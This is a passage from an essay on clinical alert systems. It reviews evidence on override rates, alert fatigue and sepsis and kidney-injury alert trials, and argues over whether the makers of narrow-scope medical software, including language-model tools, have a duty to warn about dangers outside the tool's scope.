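Newer measurements vary just as much. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) covers the same kind of alert as much of the old review and reports a similar rate. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied all alerts in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals during the first half of 2023 except those for drug interactions and allergies. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in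 *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied five alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined a rarer type, which warns that a patient's genes affect how the body handles certain painkillers. The most recent figures, in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), show how many flagged prescriptions a hospital's system stopped.

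| Source | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| van der Sijs (2006 review) | Drug alerts | 49–96%, but 27% for serious overdoses |
| *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* | 7,098 drug interaction alerts | 92% |
| Al Wahsh and colleagues | Hospital pop-ups, without drug interactions and allergies | About 95% for the most overridden, 75% for the rest |
| Samal and colleagues | 1,243 blood pressure alerts | 60%, with another 15% deferred |
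| *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided alerts* | 2,361 gene-based painkiller alerts | 37% |
| *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System* | Flagged prescriptions | Not stopped: 99% of reminders, 46% of warnings, 3% of mandatory alerts |

An average across these rows would mean little because the override rate depends so much on what the alert is about and who receives it. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the painkiller alerts, while rheumatologists overrode 57%. A plausible reason is that rheumatologists often know the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble. The override rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before.

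A member of the information systems staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston told Khan and Schnipper that an alert is "really good" if clinicians accept it 20% of the time.

### Why an override is not an error

Suppose a doctor prescribes two drugs that can both raise potassium, sees an interaction warning, checks that the patient's potassium is normal and continues. The software records an override, even though the doctor made the check the warning was meant to prompt.

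Researchers have to review patients' records to find out how often overrides are justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of drug alerts, most of which included such a review. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. For allergy alerts the range was 63% to 100%, partly because records list many reactions that aren't true allergies. For drug interaction alerts it was 0% to 95%.

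Such a wide range suggests that both the doctors' decisions and the reviewers' standards differ. Each study had its own criteria, and the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate was 12% in one study and 62% in another with the same lead author.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overridden interaction alerts from the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode the most. Even in this group, reviewers considered 68% of the overrides appropriate. But some of the other overrides involved drug combinations that put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage.

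Most overrides do not lead to harm. In the three older studies that measured it, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. In the two that also assessed whether the events were preventable, preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. Even a rate of 0.8% means many preventable events in a health system that overrides hundreds of thousands of alerts.

Alerts are often irrelevant to the patient, even when they are factually correct. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examined prescribing software at a German university hospital, which had already customised it to reduce useless alerts. The software still produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists checked 647 of them, mainly those marked severe, and found that 535 were factually correct but only 105, or 16% of those checked,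 mattered for the patient concerned. The paper reports 5.8% because it divides the 105 by all 1,799 alerts, most of which the pharmacists did not check.

Several of the useless alerts were about potassium. The software gave 28 warnings about combining a drug that can raise potassium with a product that contains very little of it, such as a laxative. Other warnings described a real risk but were for patients whose potassium was normal. The cholesterol tool's warning would avoid both mistakes because it would respond to a measured potassium level of 6.9 mmol/L, not to a drug that might raise potassium.

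The software also missed many problems. Of the 244 changes the pharmacists proposed on ward rounds, 158 were unrelated to any alert, so a low override rate would not have shown that the patients were safe.

### What happened to the patients

Override rates can understate an alert's effect, as the blood pressure alerts in the table show. Doctors overrode these alerts 60% of the time, and Samal and colleagues found that they signed only about a third of the orders they started from them. But in the randomised trial that tested the alerts, patients whose doctors saw them were more likely to get the recommended care than patients whose doctors did not (50% against 35%), and their blood pressure fell more. Many doctors had apparently dismissed the pop-up, repeated the measurement or talked to the patient, and then acted on the advice in their own way.

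The alerts also caused some mistakes. In at least four cases, a doctor seems to have accidentally ordered a drug from an alert. One patient noticed that the visit summary listed a blood pressure drug they had never taken.

Trials of alerts for *acute kidney injury*, a sudden loss of kidney function, mostly show the opposite pattern, in which care changes but patients do no better. These trials are the closest available evidence on the potassium warning. The software detects a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove from the blood, and alerts the doctor to a laboratory result already in the record.

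*For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the first randomised trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, which assigned 1,201 patients to the alert group and 1,192 to usual care. Each alert went to the patient's doctor and a pharmacist, with a link to treatment guidelines. The alerts did not measurably change care or outcomes. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* gives an odds ratio for death of 1.16, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.68, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit or a substantial harm.

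*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson et al., 2021) reports a later, larger trial by the same lead researcher, F. Perry Wilson of Yale. The trial randomised 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the usual care group.

The average doesn't show a worrying difference between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those who received usual care. Those hospitals treated only 765 patients, so the difference may be due to chance, and no one has established a mechanism. But it was large enough that a hospital can't assume an alert is harmless just because it only supplies information. Doctors who receive a warning may give fluids, stop drugs or order tests, each of which can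 harm some patients.

Later trials tested changes meant to make the alert more useful. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested an alert that named specific drugs the doctor might stop. Doctors stopped them slightly more often, but the improvement in patients' outcomes was small enough to be due to chance. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments in 2,208 patients in China. More patients received a diagnosis and treatment, but kidney function recovered no better.

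*Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports lower mortality after a South American hospital introduced a similar package. The study compared patients treated before and after the change, and more of the later patients had only mild injury, which may partly explain the lower mortality.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury, but not with fewer deaths. They were also associated with more dialysis, more consultations with kidney specialists and less use of painkillers that can damage the kidneys.

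The results may be weak partly because acute kidney injury has no quick, specific treatment. Doctors can treat a potassium of 6.9 within minutes, so a warning about it has a better chance of helping. But this argument is based on physiology, and nobody has tested it in a trial of this kind of warning.

There is even less evidence about how drug alerts affect patients. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a 2024 review of studies in primary and long-term care, lists only five studies whose main outcome was harm to patients. Most of the reviewed studies counted prescriptions or responses to alerts.

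### The sepsis model that missed most of the sepsis

Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic hospital records, built a sepsis prediction model into its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a large test. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

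The model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so a doctor who responded to every flag would have found sepsis about one time in eight. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given them timely antibiotics.

Epic later released a revised version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In 2024 another Michigan team reported that the original model did little better than chance on predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Such a model can score well when tested on old records without giving doctors any new information.

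Another sepsis system, TREWS, has done better. In a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues at five hospitals, patients were less likely to die if a clinician responded to the TREWS alert within three hours. But the study did not assign patients at random, and clinicians who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways.

Doctors' opinions had not improved much when Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 clinicians and staff at the Boston hospital in 2023 and 2024. Almost all of the clinicians found the sepsis alerts there unhelpful, and one could not recall catching a new case because of them. Yet they thought that an alert for something as serious as sepsis should miss few cases, even if that meant more false alarms. It is unclear from the interviews which model produced the alerts. Only four of about 444 clinicians answered the first invitation, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

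### Alerts that reach the wrong person

An accurate alert can also fail because it goes to someone who can't use it. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues counted about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, which users must answer before continuing. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers called these eleven *malfunctioning*, a term that covers bad timing and poor fit with people's work as well as programming errors.

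One of the eleven alerts prompted hospital nurses to arrange an assessment for patients at risk of suicide. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time. Although few dangers are more serious, an old diagnosis such as depression could trigger the alert even if the patient had come in for something else. Nurses also couldn't act on it from within the message. Another alert notified doctors that nobody had verified a patient's home medicines, often because the pharmacist hadn't finished checking them.

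A third alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. It was meant for infection control staff, but the hospital later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, though technical staff found no fault in the software. Around that time, the hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the alert, which had worked until then, became a nuisance.

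Any maker who adds an out-of-scope warning could repeat this mistake, because the warning goes to users chosen for a different job. A doctor using the cholesterol tool may be seeing the patient for ten minutes about statins, and another team may have ordered the potassium test and already started treatment. One doctor who overrode a blood pressure alert typed "Not PCP", meaning they weren't the patient's primary care physician.

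Sending the warning to more people doesn't necessarily help. A junior doctor in Newton and colleagues' study said that an alert sent to everyone was "everyone's job", and the doctors gave such alerts low priority. They were more grateful for alerts about tasks they were personally responsible for, such as listing the medicines for a patient going home, though they often dismissed these alerts.

Timing causes similar problems. A doctor who helps design alerts in Boston gave Khan and Schnipper an example: a message, shown at discharge, about a critical result that no one had acknowledged for five days. The doctor thought discharge was the wrong time for it, but that earlier, better times were already crowded with other alerts. A potassium warning in a cholesterol tool would also be badly timed, because it would appear whenever someone happened to be thinking about cholesterol.

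Existing alerts are hard to remove. Staff at the Boston hospital retire at most two of its thousands of alerts a month, partly because the committees that requested them are reluctant to give them up.

### Do rare, serious warnings behave differently?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns frequent alerts about things the software was designed to check. The potassium warning would be rare, and its subject would surprise the doctor.

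The tool would add very little to alert fatigue directly. Ten potassium warnings a year would increase the total for a clinician who already receives 5,000 alerts by 0.2%. None of the studies suggests that so small an increase would noticeably change how the clinician treats other alerts. The painkiller alerts were also infrequent, and doctors overrode them about as often in 2024 as in 2020.

If the makers of fifty limited-purpose tools all reasoned this way and each tool added ten warnings a year, the total would be 500, and many would concern the same few laboratory results. A doctor might get warnings about the same potassium level from the laboratory, the main record system and the cholesterol tool. Ancker and colleagues linked repeats like these to lower acceptance, although they counted only repeats within one system.

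The larger risk is that fatigue from other alerts will make doctors miss the rare one. Doctors still override many serious alerts. In the older studies, they overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts (compared with 53% of minor ones) and 57% of alerts about life-threatening drug interactions. In the Australian interviews, doctors sometimes judged an alert's importance by whether closing it took extra steps, and they often gave system alerts a lower priority than their other tasks.

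*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that staff who faced many false alarms began to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse. This evidence applies only loosely to messages in a record, because they reach staff differently from sensor alarms. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that researchers should study the two separately.

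The main weakness of the potassium warning is that it may reach the wrong doctor. The tumour message reaches the right doctor, but its accuracy is unknown. If its positive predictive value were as low as the Epic sepsis model's, radiologists would soon learn to dismiss it and might also start to distrust the same software's bleed alerts.

### A trial of the potassium warning

A useful trial would randomise doctors, as Samal and colleagues did. The cholesterol tool would check every patient's potassium, but only half of the doctors would see the warning. The laboratory would continue its usual phone calls for both groups. The main outcome should be how quickly someone repeats the test or treats the patient. Clicks would be a poor measure, since a doctor who closes the message may be about to phone the ward.

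The trial should also look for harm elsewhere. Researchers could compare how the two groups respond to other alerts in the following weeks, and measure whether doctors who see potassium warnings become less likely to check other blood results themselves.

The main difficulty with a trial would be its size. Suppose that without the warning, staff treat half of these patients within an hour. A trial would need about 170 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 65%. If the tool detected a danger outside its scope once in every 1,000 uses, finding that many patients would take some 340,000 uses, which is feasible for a large hospital network. Showing a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 patients in each group, or 6.4 million uses. Randomising doctors instead of patients would require even more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to receive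 similar care.

A simulation would be quicker. Van der Sijs observed junior doctors, who did not know the study's real purpose, as they handled drug alerts in invented cases, then asked them to explain their decisions. Researchers could hide one potassium warning among thirty routine alerts and vary its wording, timing and the doctor's role. This would show whether doctors notice and understand the message, but not whether they would act on it at the end of a long shift.

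The tumour message needs a different study first. The maker could run the software silently, record every possible mass it flags and compare the results with later scans and diagnoses. The Boston hospital typically tests new alerts this way for a few weeks, sometimes up to a month, but a signal this rare would need a much longer test.

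## The ethical case for warning and the objections to it

A randomised trial could show whether a potassium warning helps patients, but not whether a company that leaves it out has done anything wrong. The common law usually lets a stranger walk past someone in danger. Many moral philosophers don't, and the ethical case for warning borrows its main premise from them:

1. The signal gives reason to believe that this patient is in serious danger.
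2. Passing the signal on costs little.
3. Anyone who can prevent serious harm at little cost should do so.
4. A limit on a tool's scope does not cancel that obligation.

If all four premises are true, whoever can pass the signal on should do so. The first premise is about as secure as it could be for an unacknowledged potassium result of 6.9 mmol/L, but weak for a haemorrhage detector's hint of a tumour. Most of the objections also weaken the case for the tumour warning far more than the case for the potassium warning.

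### The drowning child and the gunpowder

Philosophers call the third premise the *duty of easy rescue*. In 1972 Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes matters very little beside a child's life. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (Nix, 2026) quotes an older example from Jeremy Bentham, in which a man with a lighted candle is about to enter a room strewn with gunpowder, and a bystander who knows about the powder lets him go in without warning him. This example is closer to a clinical warning because the rescuer only has to speak.

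Hardly anyone would defend a bystander who does nothing, but it is much less clear how far the duty to rescue extends. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) identifies two gaps, one of which is the duty's *force*, or how much a rescuer must be willing to lose. Many bioethicists require only small sacrifices, yet many people think a man ought to push his expensive sports car in front of a train if that would save a child on the line.

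The scope of the duty is also unclear. Malaria is cheap to treat, so researchers in sub-Saharan Africa may have a duty to treat a trial participant who has it, even if they are studying something else. But they could treat people outside the trial just as cheaply, and it isn't obvious where they may stop. Once the cholesterol tool starts checking potassium, it isn't obvious where its maker may stop either.

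Rulli and Millum reject the view that we must rescue only identifiable people. They argue that a victim's visibility affects our feelings but gives us no moral reason to favour that person. They discuss Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who died in 1987 after Oregon's public insurance programme refused him a bone marrow transplant. Television coverage caused outrage, but the state eventually chose to spend its money on basic care for many people who had not been on television. A duty limited to identifiable people would bind the doctor but excuse the maker, which designs for thousands of patients it will never meet. If Rulli and Millum are right, the maker can't excuse itself by pointing out that it couldn't identify the patient when its engineers wrote the code.

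They find better limits in people's roles. A lifeguard must do more for a swimmer than for someone in a burning building, but still owes the second person the ordinary duty of easy rescue that everyone has. Institutions have duties mainly to the people they serve, and a rescue can use so much of an institution's resources that it is unfair to those people. On this view, a radiologist has a strong duty to mention a mass, while a software company has at least the ordinary duty. A hospital also has to consider how much attention each warning takes away from other patients.

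A duty to report what one has noticed might not include a duty to look, and the cholesterol tool discards the potassium value without checking it. Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, argue that the two duties go together. They imagine a walker who hears a cry from a river where pranksters have raised false alarms before, and who puts the chance of a real drowning at 50%. The walker could find out whether someone is drowning by going a short way to a bridge, and they think anyone in that position should do so.

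By their account, people ought to look when looking takes little effort and the expected benefit is large in comparison. Adding a potassium cut-off is nearly that easy because the tool already receives the blood results, although device regulation adds work. A maker doesn't have to check for every disease, just as nobody has to spend a lifetime patrolling rivers.

### If nobody knows how accurate the signal is

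Nix's objection challenges the first premise. Nix argues that the duty of easy rescue applies only when the rescue is virtually certain to benefit the endangered person and to place little burden on either that person or the rescuer. An untested tumour signal does not come close to meeting those conditions.

The conditions look too strict, though. In another example from Koplin and colleagues, someone is floundering in a fast river, and a life preserver has only a 50% chance of reaching them. Almost everyone would throw it. Koplin and colleagues therefore replace certainty with *expected benefit*, which depends on both the size of the benefit and its probability. They think we should even press a button that had a 1 in 60 chance of saving a life.

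Still, Nix is right that these examples leave out the harm a mistaken warning can do. A false report of a brain tumour frightens the patient and can lead to a biopsy, whereas a life preserver that misses does the swimmer no harm. The expected benefit has to take account of that harm, which nobody can estimate for an untested signal. Even findings that a radiologist can see are often hard to interpret. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*, a systematic review, explains that radiologists tailor a scan to the problem they suspect, so the severity of an unrelated finding is often unclear.

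How much a warning's unknown accuracy matters depends on who receives it. A radiologist can check "possible mass" by looking at the scan again, but a patient who reads the same words on a portal can only worry. The maker can compare its software's signals with later diagnoses, so not knowing their accuracy is a good excuse when the product goes on sale but a poor one five years later.

### False alarms and overdiagnosis

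UK Biobank, a large British research project, has measured what happens when people learn of findings that nobody was looking for. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) compared two policies on the first 1,000 volunteers to have their brain, heart, body and bones scanned. Under one, radiographers flagged anything worrying they happened to notice while operating the scanners, and a radiologist checked it. Under the other, radiologists reviewed every image.

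| | Radiographers flag, radiologist confirms | Radiologists review everything |
|---|---|---|
| People with a possible serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Final diagnosis serious | 5 | 21 |
| Final diagnosis not serious or uncertain | 13 | 158 |

The lighter policy missed 16 of the 21 serious diagnoses, but full review alarmed 158 people who received no serious diagnosis. Twelve of them had invasive procedures, as did 11 of the people with serious diagnoses. Gibson and colleagues judged the lighter policy justifiable for the project, partly because full review would harm so many healthy volunteers.

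Nix relies on these figures but treats them as results for brain scans alone, although most of the false alarms came from the heart and body scans. In brain scans, radiologists reported a possible serious finding in 18 people, four of whom had a serious diagnosis. Nix also gives the radiologists' specificity as 19%, but it was about 84%, since they raised no alarm for 821 of the 979 people without a serious diagnosis. The positive predictive value was low, at 12% across all the scans. These corrections help the case for warning a little, but 14 false alarms out of 18 in brain scans is still a lot.

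In *overdiagnosis*, unlike in a false alarm, the condition is real, but it would never have harmed the patient. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (2013), a US government advisory body, opens *Anticipate and Communicate* with the cases of two women. The first, a medical student, volunteered for a brain imaging study, and the researcher noticed a mass. The student credits the treatment that followed with saving her life. The second collapsed during a marathon, and emergency staff found a small brain tumour. She had since spent almost ten years anxiously monitoring it, though it might never affect her health.

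When doctors first see a mass, they may not be able to tell which of these patients they are examining. Nix cites a study of 98 people who had a certain kind of brain cyst but no symptoms. After ten years, 93 of them still hadn't needed surgery. Some radiologists have begun to question the assumption that more reporting is better. Reed Smith's *Should some incidental findings not be reported by radiologists* names Matthew Davenport, a radiology professor at Michigan, as a critic of a literature that has been largely positive about incidental findings.

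Overdiagnosis hardly matters for the potassium warning, because a potassium of 6.9 is immediately dangerous and a repeat sample will usually show if the reading is false. Overdiagnosis is a serious problem for the tumour warning, but much of the harm comes from what people do afterwards, which is a reason to send the message to a radiologist first and not to let the software recommend a biopsy.

### Who has the duty?

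A tool can't have moral duties. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, argues that AI has no moral agency or intentions, so responsibility for patients stays with health professionals and their institutions. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, also says that accountability should remain with human designers or operators.

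This is true, but it only means that the third premise is about people. If a smoke alarm fails to sound during a fire because the landlord took out the battery, people may well blame the landlord, not the alarm.

The duty to warn is hard to assign because the laboratory, the hospital, the doctor and the tool's maker could each act on the potassium result, and each can reasonably expect one of the others to do so. The bioethicist Garrett, whose argument Koplin and colleagues discuss, thinks the health system should organise such rescues collectively instead of leaving them to whoever discovers the problem. Koplin and colleagues agree that this might work better, but they imagine a lifeguard who says he is too tired to save a drowning child. They argue that a passer-by should still go in, even though the lifeguard had the greater duty.

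In the potassium case, the laboratory has the lifeguard's role, and its failure to phone does not excuse a doctor who sees the result on the screen. The comparison is weaker for the tool's maker. The passer-by knows that the lifeguard has refused to help, whereas a company writing code two years earlier knows only that laboratories sometimes fail to phone.

The maker therefore has to meet its duty by planning ahead. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, a 2026 review, separates preventive responsibilities from those that arise after something goes wrong, and the preventive ones matter most for a company that will never see the patient. The company can ask its customers how often critical results go unacknowledged. Then it can add a potassium check or tell doctors plainly that the tool doesn't check potassium.

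### Scope limits protect patients too

The fourth premise faces a more awkward objection. Makers limit a tool's scope because they have tested it for some things and not for others. If they start reporting whatever looks alarming, concern for the patient at hand will seem to justify each exception, and after enough exceptions the haemorrhage detector will be used to detect many conditions it was never tested for. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* describes how a tool can be used outside its tested scope by accident. A hospital that treats both adults and children might run software designed to detect bleeding in adults on a child, and the result could falsely alarm or falsely reassure the staff.

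A patient's grave danger is not enough to justify an exception, because every proposed exception will seem to involve grave danger. A better reply starts from the limit's purpose, which is to stop people from treating untested output as tested. A tool that repeats the potassium result doesn't undermine that purpose, because the laboratory measured the number. But the tumour signal is the tool's own untested output, so the limit should apply to it. The maker can partly respect the limit by labelling the signal "accuracy unknown" and sending it only to someone who can check it.

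The objection also counts more against improvised warnings than against warning itself. Rulli and Millum write that firefighters shouldn't have to check a budget before each call, because society makes that decision beforehand. Similarly, a maker can choose a few dangers before release, test the tool on them and publish the list. Warnings about those dangers then fall within the tool's scope. But testing costs money, so the maker still has to ask how much the duty of rescue can require.

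Whitney and colleagues reach a similar position in their ethical analysis of off-label imaging AI. They accept that using such software outside its label can be medically and ethically problematic, but argue that a complete ban could mean losing some of the benefits. After comparing three models of responsibility, they favour a collective, forward-looking one in which developers, healthcare organisations, clinicians and, most importantly, patients or their representatives all help to make off-label use safe. This model has the advantage of focusing on future patients rather than on blame for past harm. But shared duties can easily be neglected, so the group would have to assign each task to a particular person.

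Opinion is divided on how strictly to limit AI to its designed purpose. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, some respondents worried that a strict limit would stifle innovation. Others preferred the designed use because it was most likely to have been evaluated. Even supporters of off-label use considered it risky.

### What doctors and geneticists have learned about incidental findings

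People in medicine have argued for years about findings that nobody was looking for. The commission calls a finding *anticipatable* if it is known to be associated with a test, and *unanticipatable* if nobody could have expected it given current science. A *secondary finding* is one that a practitioner actively looks for, though it isn't the main target. A tumour flagged by a bleed detector is now anticipatable, since published studies have traced some false alarms to dense masses. If the cholesterol tool's maker added a potassium check, high potassium would become a secondary finding.

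The commission's main advice was to plan ahead and tell people the plan. Before a test, clinicians, researchers and companies that sell tests to consumers should explain what might turn up and what they will and won't pass on. The commission didn't write this advice for makers of clinical software, but it suits a maker that hides its tumour scores. The commission also urged doctors to practise "diagnostic elegance", ordering only the tests a patient needs, which leads to fewer unexpected findings.

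It did not think researchers had a duty to look for secondary findings, because the work could divert them from producing knowledge that helps everyone. Geneticists have disagreed about the same question in ordinary care. Sequencing a patient's genome produces far more data than the original clinical question requires, much as a patient's record contains far more than a cholesterol tool needs.

In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient for any reason also search for a set list of variants that raise the risk of certain cancers and heart conditions. Many critics rejected a duty to look. They also argued that the evidence was weak, since most of what geneticists knew about the variants came from people who were already ill. Koplin and colleagues describe how such evidence could lead a healthy woman to have her ovaries removed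 because of a variant that scientists later reclassify as harmless.

Koplin and colleagues nevertheless argue that any finding important enough to disclose is also worth looking for if the cost is bearable. They conceded in 2020 that searching might still cost researchers too much, but expected a duty to search to arise as the work became cheaper. One estimate put the chance of carrying a variant on the college's list at 1.7%. Without settling the dispute, a software maker could copy the college's method and look only for a short, published list of serious, treatable dangers.

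### The right not to know

Some people would rather not learn that they are likely to get a disease. The college's original policy gave patients no choice about the listed variants, but after much criticism it added an opt-out in 2014. The commission wanted clinicians to respect a patient's preference not to know as far as their professional duties allow. It let researchers either offer an opt-out or decline to enrol people who would refuse lifesaving findings. If a researcher unexpectedly found something potentially lifesaving about a person who had opted out, the researcher was to ask an ethics board what to do.

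People can misunderstand even a carefully explained policy. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed that the project would tell them about any potentially serious finding. Of the 607 who later answered questions about their consent, 26% wrongly thought they could choose whether to be told about such findings.

The right not to know gives the maker of the cholesterol tool almost no reason to leave out a warning about potassium. The patient gave blood so that doctors could look at the results, and can still refuse treatment. The right matters more when a scan shows a slow-growing tumour with no good treatment. But the warning would go to a radiologist who is reading the scan anyway, and the patient and doctor could still decide how much to discuss.

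### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of this debate concerns research volunteers, but a researcher's main job is to produce knowledge, while a doctor's is to look after the patient. *Preliminary Clinical Evaluation in Cross‐Sectional Imaging*, a study of radiographers, cautions that guidance on incidental findings in research may not transfer to clinical practice, because roles and responsibilities differ. Even if a researcher has no duty to look for a tumour, a radiologist whose job is to read the whole scan still does.

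The debate is also mostly about whether to tell people something about themselves. Warning is easier to justify for the two clinical tools because their messages would go to a professional, who can check them first. The potassium result isn't even an incidental finding in the ordinary sense, since somebody ordered the test.

Software complicates the duty to warn, partly because a tumour score can stay hidden. A badly chosen cut-off also causes needless alarm in every hospital that bought the product, whereas one overcautious radiologist may alarm a few dozen patients.

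### A duty to reread old radiology reports

Radiologists often recommend a follow-up scan that never happens, because the doctor who ordered the first scan overlooks the recommendation or doesn't tell the patient. *AI and Incidental Findings*, an article by Cyphers, Krishnasamy and Weintraub in Columbia University's bioethics journal, argues that radiologists should now use language software to search recent reports for these lost recommendations. Rereading thousands of reports by hand would have taken too much time from current patients. A technician can now run the search without taking that time, so the duty of easy rescue applies.

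The problem they describe is common. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of 3,235 emergency visits in Boston, in which radiologists recommended further imaging in 7.9% of reports. In 51% of those cases, the recommendation was missing from the discharge summary. Software can find such recommendations fairly well. A Northwestern University system that searched for recommendations for lung follow-up flagged 5.15% of imaging studies, or 68 a day, with a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 99.5%. If those rates held in daily use, about nine in ten flags would be correct.

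The argument is more convincing here than for the tumour signal, because a radiologist has already seen the finding and judged that it needs follow-up. The software only has to find the radiologist's sentence. When an experimental tumour detector is run over old images, the case that worried the Emory group, there is no assurance that a radiologist has made that judgement.

The search takes little effort, but somebody then has to find out whether the patient had the follow-up scan elsewhere, make contact and arrange an appointment. Cyphers and colleagues think this work could draw radiologists at smaller centres away from current patients, and they accept that the duty lapses where it would. They also doubt that the duty covers scans from many years ago, because by now a cancer may have done its damage, or the finding may have proved harmless.

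They expect a search to turn up few missed findings. The Boston figures suggest that some hospitals could find a great many, although a doctor may have told the patient about a finding without writing it in the summary. A hospital could start by counting the missed findings in the past year's reports.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the cholesterol tool detects a slightly low vitamin D level. The result is probably right, and mentioning it would take one line. But the patient isn't in serious danger, so the first premise fails and there is no duty of rescue.

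Koplin and colleagues' version of the duty gives a less clear answer, because even a small benefit can be large compared with a few seconds of a doctor's time. It works only if we also count the attention those seconds take from more important messages. *A Just Standard* (Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu, 2021) describes a scheme by Susan Wolf and colleagues that answers more directly. It sorts findings into those researchers must disclose, those they may disclose and those they shouldn't offer. The last group includes findings of little medical importance and findings whose importance nobody can establish, which would rule out sending patients an untested tumour score.

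*An unlikely but fatal hazard.* Suppose that a signal on a head scan means a fatal but treatable condition in one patient out of 60. The button example suggests that the maker should pass it on. But pressing the button harms nobody when it fails, whereas a false alarm can harm a patient. About 8% of the UK Biobank volunteers with false alarms had an invasive procedure, and at that rate 59 false alarms would lead to four or five. If a radiologist can rule out most of the false alarms by looking at each scan again for a minute, an hour of work could save a life, and the duty holds. The duty is much weaker if the first step is a letter to all 60 patients.

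If a maker hides its software's bleed flags for children because it tested the software only on adults, children lose an early warning that adults get. Lower accuracy in children doesn't by itself justify hiding the flags. An alert that is right 80% of the time in adults and 40% of the time in children is worth checking in both, provided the radiologist sees the figure for the patient's age group. If nobody has measured the figure for children, the maker should state that in the alert.

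Missed bleeds are a worse problem. If the software misses more of them in children, staff will be falsely reassured when no alert appears, and better wording on the alerts won't help. A limitation notice would help somewhat, but in the long run fairness requires someone to test the software on children.

A warning achieves nothing when the clinician almost certainly knows about the danger already, as when a kidney specialist opens the cholesterol tool ten minutes after acknowledging a potassium of 6.9 and ordering treatment. But the tool's maker has reason not to assume that every competent doctor knows, because half of the Boston discharge summaries left out a recommendation that a radiologist had written down. If the record shows whether anyone has acknowledged the result, the tool can leave the specialist alone and warn the doctor whose patient's result has been unread since the morning.

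## Language-model tools: staying in scope and recognising danger

Suppose the maker of the cholesterol tool rebuilds it on a *large language model*, the kind of AI that runs ChatGPT. The old tool couldn't recognise a potassium of 6.9 mmol/L as dangerous because nobody had programmed it to. The new one probably can, since the same model, without the maker's restrictions, would explain hyperkalaemia to a medical student. The maker restricts it to cholesterol with written instructions, such as "discuss only cholesterol treatment", and perhaps a filter that blocks answers on other subjects.

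If the maker gives the model the whole record as text, the model processes the potassium result along with everything else. This weakens the maker's best excuse, which is that its software never looked at the potassium. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the maker's log contains a line such as "potassium 6.9, dangerous, but not my task", the tool has produced something close to an explicit finding, which the maker's own restrictions have kept from the doctor.

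The maker could send the model only the cholesterol results, which would leave the maker in the same position as with the old tool. But it would lose much of the benefit of a language model, which can read free-text notes, such as one that mentions muscle pain on an earlier statin.

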